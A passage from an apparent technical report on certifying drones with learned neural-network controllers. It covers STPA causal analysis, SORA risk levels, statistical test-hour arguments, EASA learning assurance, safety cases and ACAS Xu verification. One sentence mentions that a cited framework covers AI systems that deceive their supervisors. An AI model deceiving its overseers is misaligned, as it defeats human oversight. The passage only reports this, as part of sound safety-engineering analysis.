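A command can be unsafe in four ways, and braking at the edge of the flight geography illustrates all of them. As in the earlier example, the contingency volume is 40 m wide, and the drone enters it at 15 m/s and decelerates at 5 m/s². Braking takes 3 seconds and 22.5 m, so the drone can travel at most 17.5 m into the volume before it starts to brake.

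- The network may not brake at all.
- It may brake when braking is dangerous, for example by tilting sharply beside a wall.
- It may brake too late. The drone stays inside only if braking starts within about 1.16 seconds. After a delay of 1.4 seconds, it stops 3.5 m outside.
- It may stop braking too soon. If the network starts after 1 second but brakes for only 2 seconds, the drone is still moving outwards at 5 m/s with 5 m left.

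The fourth step is the most useful for sorting causes. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, separates scenarios that explain an unsafe command from scenarios in which a correct command is not carried out properly. Specialists, including the UK aviation regulator, operators and helicopter pilots, reviewed the results. Their knowledge matters because the method organises the search for causes but can't supply the facts about a particular aircraft.

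Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, list causes for AI systems according to the part of the control loop where they arise. One of these parts is the process model, which is the controller's understanding of the machine it controls. The same parts can organise the reasons why the delivery drone might fail to stop in time:

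| Part of the loop | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Control algorithm | The reward favoured fast deliveries and ignored the distance to the edge, so the network learned to brake at the last moment |
| Process model | The network's position estimate is 3 m too far from the edge |
| Sensors | Position readings arrive 0.2 seconds late |
| Actuators | Worn motors provide a deceleration of only 4 m/s² |
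| Controlled process | The parcel is heavier than any in training, so the drone slows less than the network expects |

With the planned delay of 1 second, the drone stops 2.5 m short of the edge. The position error, the late readings and the worn motors would each use up this margin. Smaller problems can also use it up together. An extra delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.5 m to the stopping distance, and a drop in deceleration from 5 to 4.7 m/s² adds about 1.4 m. With either one alone, the drone still stops before the edge, but with both it stops about 0.4 m past it.

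Barrett and colleagues designed their framework for systems in which a human is the controller and the AI is part of what the human controls, and they exclude automated AI controllers. Applying their list to the network's own control loop therefore extends the framework, but only modestly, because the parts come from standard STPA.

The framework applies directly to the remote pilot's loop because many of its causes are false beliefs that a person holds about an AI system. The pilot may overestimate what the network can do, or may not know that conditions have changed since training. For example, a pilot who has seen the drone brake early on every calm day may wait a moment before ordering it to land, long enough for it to leave the operational volume. The framework also includes AI systems that deceive their supervisors, but this is hardly a concern for a flight controller that has no representation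 of its pilot.

There is little evidence yet about how well the framework works. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found it straightforward to apply but did not compare it with other methods. They also acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list of causes.

### Five faults of a learned controller

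Five kinds of fault deserve particular attention in a learned controller:

- Unfamiliar inputs are situations unlike those in training, such as two gusts from opposite sides within a second.
- A badly specified training objective leaves out something important. The delivery drone's reward might ignore its distance from the edge.
- A perception error is a mistake about the surroundings. If the drone uses a second network to find landing spots in camera images, that network might mistake a pond for flat ground.
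- A gap between simulation and reality means that the controller learned on an inaccurate model. The simulated motors may respond faster than the real ones, for example.
- A wrong estimate of its own state is a mistake about the drone's position, speed or tilt.

The faults overlap. If the simulated motors are too fast, the real drone's ordinary motion is itself an unfamiliar input. A state estimate can also be wrong because a camera misread the ground. Most of the existing categories predate learned controllers, so placing the faults in them takes some interpretation:

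| Fault | SORA group | ICAO code | NASA factor | Part of the STPA loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Adverse conditions or technical issue | LOC-I, system failure or turbulence | External hazard, then inadequate control-system design or validation | Control algorithm |
| Badly specified objective | Technical issue | System failure or LOC-I | Inadequate control-system design or validation | Control algorithm |
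| Perception error | Technical issue | System failure or navigation error | Sensor-system inadequacy, then wrong response | Sensors, then process model |
| Simulation gap | Technical issue | System failure or LOC-I | Inadequate control-system design or validation | Control algorithm, which does not suit the controlled process |
| Wrong estimate of own state | Technical issue or external systems | System failure or navigation error | Navigation or sensor failure, then wrong response | Process model |

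Under SORA, all five faults can count as technical issues, alongside broken motors. This is accurate but not very informative, because a designer can replace a motor without knowing anything about training. ICAO has at least two plausible codes for each fault, so the statistics depend on which one an investigator chooses.

The NASA factors preserve more detail about the cause, particularly when the network responds badly to a false reading. However, a badly specified objective and a simulation gap both fall under inadequate design or validation, even though the makers would fix the first by rewriting the reward and the second by improving the simulator.

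STPA preserves the most detail about the causes because analysts also write a scenario that connects the unsafe command to its cause and the conditions in which it occurs. Its categories alone are not much finer than those of the other methods, and three of the five faults involve the control algorithm. But an engineer who reads in the scenario that the reward did not include the distance to the edge knows what to change.

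### Errors and single failures

None of the five faults has to involve a failure in EASA's sense, which excludes errors even though they may cause failures. A rule that a system must survive any single failure can therefore miss all five. To check that a system meets such a rule, a designer typically assumes that each part breaks in turn and adds a spare where the result would be unacceptable.

Suppose the makers install three processors that run the same network and vote on every command. If one processor fails, the other two outvote it. But if the network brakes too late because of its training, all three processors issue the same late command, and voting doesn't correct it. The drone can pass the single-failure check with this fault still in place.

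The accident data also suggest that single failures cause only some losses of control. In 26 of the 126 accidents that Belcastro and Foster studied (21%), a system fault led to the loss of control, and the only other factor was an upset in 15 of them. A strict single-failure rule would cover a smaller share, because their system faults include design flaws and software errors.

A designer can close much of this gap by treating a bad command as a starting point for the analysis, whatever its cause. The analysis would then cover what happens if the network commands full tilt, no braking or a very fast descent while every part is working.

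### Keeping the existing categories

There are good reasons not to replace the existing categories with STPA. Authorities need to count accidents, and STPA's scenarios are hard to count because two teams may describe the same cause at different levels of detail or draw different control structures. SORA's groups also have objectives attached, and a new group for learned controllers would achieve little until people agreed on objectives for it.

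Finer categories would also require evidence that investigators often lack, and a detailed code based on a guess would be worse than a broad one that is correct. To distinguish a badly specified objective from a simulation gap, investigators would probably need the reward, the simulator and the exact version of the network, and would then have to reproduce the flight. The cause of 32 of the 100 small-drone mishaps is unknown, so many investigators could not have filled in even a simple form.

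If the meaning of LOC-I changed, analysts could also no longer compare new figures with old ones. But ICAO's categories have changed before and remained useful. In 2008 ICAO gave bird strikes their own category and suggested that users recode older records to match. In 2011 it added notes on lost datalinks for unmanned aircraft.

A similar note for learned controllers could require investigators to code both LOC-I and a system failure whenever a network's command leads to a loss of control that would count as LOC-I if a pilot had given the same command. The imaginary fleet's count would then stay at 20 instead of appearing to improve. A separate marker for learned controllers would let analysts find these accidents without reading every report.

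The delivery drone's operator doesn't have to wait for such a change. It can give the authority the SORA group and any ICAO codes that apply, and keep a fuller entry in its own log. For the flight over the field, the entry would include the network version, the 1.4-second delay before braking, the wind and load, and the part of the control loop where the delay arose, or "unknown" if nobody could establish it.

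## Setting a tolerable rate and knowing what tests can show

An operator that logs every loss of control still needs to know what rate is tolerable. SORA derives that rate from the harm it aims to prevent. EASA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the operation. This matches the risk that crewed aircraft pose to bystanders, which EASA regards as socially acceptable.

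For the delivery drone, the target works out to about one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours. A company can check that rate by flying, whereas checking the death rate directly would take millions of hours.

### From deaths to losses of control

The two rates are linked by a multiplication:

deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × deaths per loss of control

Suppose that a crashing drone kills everyone within an area of 20 m². At a density of 500 people per square kilometre, there is one person for every 2,000 m², so a crash at a random spot kills 0.01 people on average. To cause no more than one death per million hours, the drone may lose control at most once per 10,000 hours. If roofs protect nine people in ten, a crash kills 0.001 people on average, and the limit becomes one loss of control per 1,000 hours. Over a suburb with ten times as many people per square kilometre and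 the same protection, the limit returns to one per 10,000 hours.

Applicants don't need to do this calculation under SORA, which works in factors of ten. EASA's guidance gives limits of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ losses of control per flight hour for SAIL IV, V and VI, and its worked figures for SAIL III imply 10⁻³. For SAIL II, Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper in the Estonian transport authority's register, assumes less than one loss in a hundred hours. The aerospace company Safran used the same figure in a comment to EASA. The tolerable rate for SAIL n is therefore about 10⁻ⁿ losses per hour. The target for deaths is the same at every level, as Pizziol pointed out to EASA, so the levels differ in how deadly a loss of control is assumed to be.

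EASA nevertheless describes the SAIL as "not quantitative". An applicant has to meet the 17 safety objectives but doesn't have to prove a rate. The rates explain why the objectives become stricter at higher levels, but meeting all 17 doesn't measure how often a drone loses control.

The limit covers losses from every cause, including weather and human error. EASA assumes that technical problems traditionally account for 10% of them, so at SAIL III the drone and its external systems may cause about one loss per 10,000 hours. A learned controller does most of a pilot's work. If mistakes that a pilot used to make now count as technical problems, the 10% share may be too small. Manufacturers could reasonably ask for a larger share if they show why the other causes have become rarer.

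A limit per hour also does not cap the total. Fifty delivery drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year could lose control 50 times a year and kill one person every 20 years. A thousand such fleets could kill 50 people a year, even if every operator met the target exactly.

### How the delivery drone reaches SAIL III

The SAIL depends on two classes, one for risk to people on the ground and one for risk to crewed aircraft. The initial ground risk class (GRC) comes from a table with columns for increasing drone size and speed and rows for increasing population density. The delivery drone, at 2.5 m and 30 m/s, belongs in the column for aircraft up to 3 m and 35 m/s. Its initial GRC is 5 over areas with fewer than 500 people per km².

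That density has to hold in the most crowded part of the route and its buffer, not just on average. For flights as low as the drone's, EASA suggests a population map with squares 200 m wide. At 500 people per km², such a square holds 20 people, and a row of ten houses could exceed that. A collection point may therefore have to be at the edge of a village instead of in the middle. In *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models*, del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov (2025) object that these grid sizes suit very low flights badly. All three work for drone companies, which have an interest in looser rules, but the arithmetic supports their concern.

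They also found that the current edition usually gives a higher class than the previous one. For a drone of this size flying out of the pilot's sight over an area of this density, the class rose from 4 to 5. According to the change record in JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), the new table comes from a quantitative model in one of SORA's annexes.

Operators can lower the class with mitigations, and each point of reduction corresponds to roughly a 90% cut in the number of people at risk. Sheltering takes one point off the delivery drone's class, bringing its final GRC to 4. This reduction requires that the drone would not break through the roof of an ordinary house and that most people below are under adequate cover.

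The air risk class (ARC) runs from ARC-a, where crewed aircraft almost never fly, to ARC-d, where they are common. It depends on height, nearby aerodromes, whether air traffic control manages the airspace, and whether the area is urban or rural. A route below 100 m in uncontrolled rural airspace is normally ARC-b.

The air targets are one mid-air collision per 10 million hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion in mostly controlled airspace. Transpordiamet explains the gap by assuming that every collision kills everyone on board, with 5 people in a light aircraft and 500 in an airliner. Both targets then come to one death per 2 million drone hours.

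To find the SAIL, EASA provides a table that reduces to a simple rule. Subtract 1 from the final GRC, with I as the lowest possible result. The air risk class sets a minimum of I for ARC-a, II for ARC-b, IV for ARC-c and VI for ARC-d, and the higher of the two numbers applies. The delivery drone's ground risk gives III and its air risk gives II, so it is at SAIL III. Small changes would move it:

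| Case | Final GRC | ARC | SAIL | Tolerated losses of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone as planned | 4 | b | III | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| No credit for sheltering | 5 | b | IV | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| One map square above 500 people per km² | 5 | b | IV | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Authority treats a village as urban airspace | 4 | c | IV | 1 per 10,000 hours |
| Route only over fewer than 50 people per km² | 3 | b | II | 1 per 100 hours |

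The village case is a real possibility, because EASA's definition of a populated area includes any part of a settlement that people substantially use for homes, business or recreation. The operator would be wise to resolve this with the authority before buying test time.

### Three thousand hours without a loss

Suppose that the makers fly the drone for a long time and never lose control. How long is long enough? Let λ be the true number of losses per hour. If losses happen independently and at a constant rate, they follow a Poisson process, the standard model for rare random events, and the chance of seeing none in T hours is

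P(no losses) = e^(−λT)

A drone that loses control once per 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 hours without a loss, but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. A clean record of 3,000 hours is therefore good evidence that the true rate is lower. For any other limit, setting the chance to 5% gives

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Statisticians call this the rule of three. EASA uses it to set minimum test hours of 30, 300 and 3,000 for SAIL I, II and III. In the table below, the hours for SAIL V and beyond come from extending the formula, and the last column is based on an assumed fleet of ten drones that each fly eight hours a day.

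| Level | Limit per hour | Hours without a loss | Time for ten drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL I | 10⁻¹ | 30 | Less than a day |
| SAIL II | 10⁻² | 300 | 4 days |
| SAIL III | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| SAIL IV | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1 year |
| SAIL V | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 years |
| SAIL VI | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic failure in an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100,000 years |

At SAIL III, an operator with 3,000 suitable hours can count them towards particular objectives, as evidence for its procedures, crew coordination, displays and weather limits. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) spreads a nominal 3,000 hours across a test plan, so a designer cannot collect them all on one easy route.

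The 95% confidence that EASA attaches to these figures means that a drone exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that a drone which passes is 95% likely to meet the limit, though people often read it that way.

Even a drone that loses control only once per 10,000 hours, ten times better than SAIL III requires, has a 26% chance of losing control at least once in a 3,000-hour test and so failing it. For a 95% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one loss of control per 58,000 hours. EASA's figures assume no failures during the test. The makers could instead plan a test that allows one failure, which would take about 4,700 hours to give the same confidence that the drone meets the requirement, but they would have to choose that plan before starting.

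The test also leaves most of the original target unchecked. Going from one loss per 1,000 hours to one death per million hours requires another factor of 1,000, which comes from the map, the sheltering credit and the assumed size of the crash area. If sheltering protects only half the people below instead of nine in ten, the drone could pass its test and still be five times as deadly as SORA assumes.

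### Where EASA stops

EASA's guidance contradicts itself about SAIL IV. The section that lists the test hours rules out the method at SAIL IV and above. But the passages on operational procedures and crew coordination allow it "up to and including IV", and a note beside the crew coordination passage describes it as infeasible only for SAIL V and VI. Both passages refer back to the section with the hours, which has no figure for SAIL IV, so an applicant who relied on them would be allowed to use the method but would not know how many hours of testing were needed.

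*GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), is largely the same text, but it adds a figure of 30,000 hours for SAIL IV. It rules out the method only above SAIL V, but gives no hours for SAIL V.

EASA doesn't explain its choice, but cost is probably part of the reason. Flying thirty thousand hours would take ten drones a year, and a single loss of control in the eleventh month could mean starting again. That is expensive for a small manufacturer but feasible for a large delivery company. The method is also less necessary at SAIL IV, because EASA has to verify the design. At SAIL V and VI, it has to issue a type certificate, the approval that crewed aircraft need. Until EASA corrects the text, a cautious applicant at SAIL IV should treat flight hours as supporting evidence for procedures and expect to prove the design in other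 ways.

### Rates that nobody can test

Airliner designers have to show a much lower rate, no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying day and night.

Actual test programmes are much shorter. European rules require 300 hours of function and reliability flying for some new aircraft, according to guidance reproduced by Sassofia (2023), a training company. On their own, 300 hours without a failure could support an upper limit no lower than one failure per 100 hours. EASA explained to a commenter on similar rules for electric vertical take-off aircraft that the hours are meant to show that a design has matured in regular use, and that applicants have to deal with critical failures separately.

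They can do that for hardware by multiplying probabilities. If two independent pumps each fail once per 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 10 billion. ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) describes how SORA multiplies a 1 in 1,000 chance that a drone leaves its operational volume by a 1 in 10 chance that flight termination fails, to get a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flyaway. The result is right only if termination still works nine times in ten after the fault that made the drone leave that volume.

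This reasoning is much weaker for software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no statistical method could establish the low failure rates that airliners need. Direct testing takes too long. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of bugs during development, need nearly as much testing to establish such low rates. Running several separately written programs and voting on their outputs would help if the programs failed independently, but confirming that they do would also take an impossibly long test.

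In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a rational person should believe after T hours without a failure. Someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate should then give the system a 50% chance of surviving another T hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = T/(T + t)

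After 3,000 clean hours, the delivery drone would have a 75% chance of completing the next 1,000 hours cleanly, but only a 23% chance of completing the next 10,000. Anyone who believes in a rate of one per billion hours after any feasible test must have been almost convinced before the test began. Some people may have good grounds for that, such as a very simple design or a proof, but their confidence then comes almost entirely from those grounds rather than from the test flights.

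Neither argument counts against testing the delivery drone, because its limit is a million times looser than the airliner's. Both apply to flying the same network over a city at SAIL VI.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before selling the cars.

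Large fleets can now drive these distances. Waymo's driverless taxis passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week covers 275 million in under three years. But even 100 million miles without a death would not rule out a rate of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Injuries are easier to assess because they are more common. Human drivers caused about 77 per 100 million miles, so that distance is enough to show a large improvement. Waymo's miles came from taxis already carrying passengers, which fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving alone cannot prove safety before sale. The software also changed during those miles, so the record does not measure a single version.

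### What the formula assumes about a learned controller

The rule of three assumes that test flights resemble later flights, that flight hours are independent of each other, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions can be doubtful for a conventional drone. A learned controller makes the first two more doubtful, and an adaptive one can violate the third completely.

Suppose the drone completes its 3,000 hours without a loss but meets winds above 8 m/s for only 60 of them. For strong winds alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or one loss per 20 hours. If the operator then opens a route through a windy valley, where such winds blow a fifth of the time, the tests can't exclude a rate of one loss per 100 hours from strong winds. That is ten times the SAIL III limit, even though every flight stays within the approved wind limit of 10 m/s.

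EASA tries to prevent this by requiring tests that fully represent the operator's flights, including the limits and corners of what the drone can do. This works well when the worst cases lie at the extremes, as they often do for conventional controllers. A network can also fail under an unremarkable combination of conditions that its training missed, such as moderate wind, half load and a left turn. Testers are unlikely to choose that exact combination. More varied flights give them a better chance of finding it, so makers should vary wind, load and route together instead of one at a time.

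The hours must also be independent. Ten drones with the same frozen network, flying the same road on the same calm morning, add ten hours to the log but perhaps only one new test of the network. If hours come in groups of ten that succeed or fail together, 3,000 hours amount to 300 separate tests, and they support a rate of only one loss per 100 hours instead of one per 1,000. The same ten hours may still provide good evidence about ten sets of motors, which wear separately. EASA's request for an "acceptable sample size" of aircraft addresses the motors, but flying more copies of one network does not make its errors independent.

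A frozen controller fits the last assumption well. It doesn't get tired, forget its training or pick up bad habits, so in this respect 3,000 hours are better evidence about it than about a crew. The rest of the drone still ages, and EASA expects designers to set life limits for parts based on the longest-serving test aircraft. Design changes are harder to handle. After any loss of control in testing, the CAA requires an investigation of the root cause. If the designer then modifies the drone, it also requires an analysis of which earlier hours still count. An engineer who replaces a bracket can usually argue that most do, but that argument is much harder to make after retraining, which may alter every parameter of the network at once.

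CAA also warns that some systems, including software, can't be analysed accurately by hours of operation. It recommends other methods for these, including model checking, a form of automated proof. The warning applies to neural networks at least as much as to ordinary code. For the delivery drone, 3,000 clean hours in varied conditions would be strong evidence about the whole operation but weaker evidence about the network, which also needs separate evidence.

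### Earning a higher SAIL

Operators can build up some of these hours in service instead of in tests. EASA allows an operator to start at a low SAIL and use a long enough record of safe flight to move up. In its example, an operator at SAIL II may fly over up to 500 people per km². After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it may move to SAIL III and fly over up to 5,000 people per km², with everything else unchanged.

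To receive the credit, the operator has to show that the more crowded area brings no new hazards, or deal with any that it does through tests or analysis. Differences between the drones must not undermine the record. The credit covers only a denser population, so the designer must provide new evidence for stronger winds or heavier parcels. Operators may pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent, which could help several small companies that use the same model.

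The delivery company could use this rule from the beginning by first serving farms in areas with fewer than 50 people per km², where it would need only SAIL II. Ten drones flying four hours a day would collect 3,000 hours in 75 days, and a clean record would support the move to the villages at SAIL III. Moving to SAIL IV would take 30,000 hours under the UK text, but EASA's section on test hours does not allow operators to reach that level this way.

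Earning hours in service has a statistical trap. Suppose that the drone really loses control once per 1,000 hours, and that the operator restarts the count after each loss. Any given attempt at 3,000 clean hours has only a 5% chance of success, but an operator who keeps flying will eventually succeed. On average it takes about 19,000 hours:

(e^(λT) − 1)/λ = (e³ − 1)/0.001 ≈ 19,000

By then the drone will have lost control about 19 times, and its rate will not have improved. A fleet of ten flying four hours a day would reach that point in 16 months.

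A restart is fair when the operator has found the cause of a loss and fixed it, because the earlier hours were then flown by what is effectively a different drone. An operator with a learned controller can easily retrain the network, see the fault disappear in the simulator and declare it fixed. The authority can guard against this by asking for every hour and every loss since the first flight, along with the reason for each restart. A record of 3,000 clean hours deserves credit if it follows one well-understood motor fault, but very little if it follows 19 unexplained losses.

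## Assuring a controller that is fixed after training

Three thousand flight hours without an incident would give an authority good evidence about the delivery drone's motors and crew, but weaker evidence about its neural network. Authorities had a similar problem with ordinary flight software, because nobody can fly long enough to find every error in it. They responded by examining how a company specifies, writes and checks its code. EASA is now extending this approach to networks that do not change after training.

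### Requirements, code and coverage

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it. Developers assign the software a level based on the worst effect an error could have, and that level determines how much checking they must do.

They then write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones and write code to meet them. Traceability means that an assessor can follow each requirement to its code and test, and each piece of code back to a requirement. For example, the cruise control's braking requirement would lead to a line or two of code and a test in which someone brakes.

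The developers base their tests on the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. This measure is called structural coverage:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement |
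| D | Minor | No coverage target |

If no test runs a line of code, the developers may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the line may do something nobody wanted. Measuring coverage can therefore expose unwanted behaviour that requirements-based tests would miss.

Code coverage can't show whether a neural network has been tested thoroughly. Suppose the drone's network has 20 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and six outputs, one for each motor. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds them up, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if not. The network has about 5,900 parameters, but the code that runs it is a few short loops containing one decision, which is whether a sum is positive. A single set of sensor readings runs every line, and it almost certainly takes the decision both ways, because some of the 128 sums will be positive and others negative. Bezzecchi,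 Fabre and Cofer likewise point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test can achieve 100% coverage.

The drone's behaviour depends on the controller's parameters, which the code treats as data. If an engineer replaced every parameter with a random number, the drone would tumble on take-off, but the same test would probably still run every line of code. Each neuron can be on or off, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) patterns, each with its own formula for the motor commands. Many of these patterns never occur, but one test exercises only one of them. Some researchers count the neurons that a test activates instead of the lines it runs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that this also provides little evidence about the safety of the whole system.

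Traceability also fails, because no single parameter can be traced to the requirement to brake. DO-178C is still useful for the loops themselves, for example to show that they finish on time and don't overwrite memory.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which covers finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Developers should then be able to show that the trained network meets its requirements and works on inputs it has not seen before. EASA developed the basic process with the company Daedalean. Engineers often draw development as a V, with design going down the left side and verification coming up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

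EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 2, March 2024) gives the most detailed account of how to assure a controller that is fixed after training. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. The delivery drone's network learned by trial and error, so its makers have to adapt several of the paper's steps.

Assurance begins with defining the operating domain. A wind limit of 10 m/s is clear enough for a pilot, but the network's designers also need to know the range of every input and which combinations can occur. If parcels may hang up to 5 cm off-centre, for example, the domain should include a 5 kg parcel hanging 5 cm off-centre in a 10 m/s crosswind.

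The makers next set requirements for the data, such as completeness, accuracy and correct labels. They divide the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set that they keep back until the end. The drone's data come from a simulator, so most of these requirements have to apply to the simulator. For example, the makers might specify how closely simulated thrust must match thrust measured on a test stand. A simulator also makes it easy to fill gaps in the data. If the makers draw wind speeds evenly from 0 to 10 m/s, a fifth of the simulated flights will have winds above 8 m/s, however rare such winds are at the depot.

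During training, the makers record everything needed to trace a version of the network back to its origins. For the drone, this includes the simulator, the reward, the training settings and the random numbers. An applicant who wants credit for the training tools themselves must qualify them, which means showing that they can be trusted. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely on these tools as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen network.

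The makers then verify that network against performance targets, using data it has not seen. They also check that small disturbances to its inputs don't cause large changes in its commands. EASA asks for a numerical bound on generalisation, which is how well performance carries over to new cases. Suppose the drone leaves its operational volume in 10 of 100,000 random simulated flights. The makers can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 17 in 100,000, but only for flights drawn from the same simulator. If the simulator models gusts between buildings incorrectly, the bound doesn't apply to real flights through those gusts.

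Finally, the makers verify the network on the computer that will run it in flight. They usually train it on powerful machines with precise arithmetic, while a small flight computer may round each number to one of 256 values. If a tilt command can range from −45° to +45°, this gives steps of about 0.35°, which may be harmless in cruise but cause a slight wobble in the hover. The makers have to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. If they later change the processor, they must work out which evidence to produce again.

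### The rules in late 2026

Applicants already have to follow much of this process case by case. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a rule for projects that the ordinary regulations don't fully cover. It requires the applicant to meet each applicable objective in the concept paper.

General rules are taking longer. On 10 November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (NPA 2025-07), which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence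 Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not been published by September.

EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. This draft is more relevant to the delivery drone because it adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", which operates with little or no human involvement in real time.

The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a later target, the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, apparently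 now due at the end of the year.

Its first issue will apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only to supervised learning, networks that do not adapt in operation, and software up to level C. It will not cover reinforcement learning before a second issue. EUROCAE plans a separate report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

The FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) still cited the roadmap's first version in October 2026. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and starts with frozen networks in less critical roles. It contains no detailed certification rules, and applicants agree on the evidence with the FAA for each project.

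Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project, in which Collins Aerospace used a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted the network's design and operating conditions, a description of its data and training, and test results. The FAA agreed to this as a way of showing compliance. But the software was at level D and the pilot could ignore its advice, so the project is a weak precedent for a network that drives the motors.

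### A structured safety argument

An assessor could receive all this evidence and still not know why it shows that the drone is safe. In SACE, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues address this problem by organising the work in eight stages that lead to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

The argument begins with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. To support this claim, the designer argues that the operating context is defined well enough, that the list of hazardous scenarios is adequate, and that a "safe operating concept" deals with those scenarios. From this concept, the designer derives safety requirements for the whole system and then for its parts. At each level, the designer considers what could fail and must either provide evidence that each requirement is met or pass it down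 to the next level.

For the delivery drone, part of the argument might run like this:

1. The drone stays inside its operational volume.
2. If it enters the contingency volume at up to 15 m/s, it stops within 40 m.
3. The network commands full braking whenever the drone is in that volume and moving outwards.
4. The motors then slow the drone by at least 4.5 m/s², starting within one second.

An assessor can question each step separately. Learning assurance bears mostly on step 3, and maintenance records and flight tests bear on step 4. SACE also marks points where the designer must justify confidence in something the argument depends on, such as the list of hazards. A designer who followed only a list of learning objectives could produce a well-documented network that met the wrong requirement.

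The two approaches therefore complement each other. SACE does not cover individual components and refers readers to separate York guidance for those that use machine learning. It also assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", which SORA does for the drone. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage and its part of the argument.

### A proof about 45 networks

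For step 3, instead of testing a sample of cases, the designer could try to prove that the network always commands braking. The best-known proofs of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. An early prototype stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

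The system uses a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. The outputs are scores for the five possible advisories, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues presented a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network does not report "clear of conflict". "Close, directly ahead and approaching" means a region R of inputs:

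- distance ρ from 1,500 to 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 m)
- angle θ to the other aircraft from −0.06 to 0.06 radians (about 3° either side of straight ahead)
- relative heading ψ of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost head-on
- own speed of at least 980 feet per second, and the other aircraft's of at least 960 (each about 300 m/s)

If y_clear is the score for "clear of conflict" and the other four scores are y₁ to y₄, the property is

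y_clear(x) > min(y₁(x), y₂(x), y₃(x), y₄(x)) for every x in R

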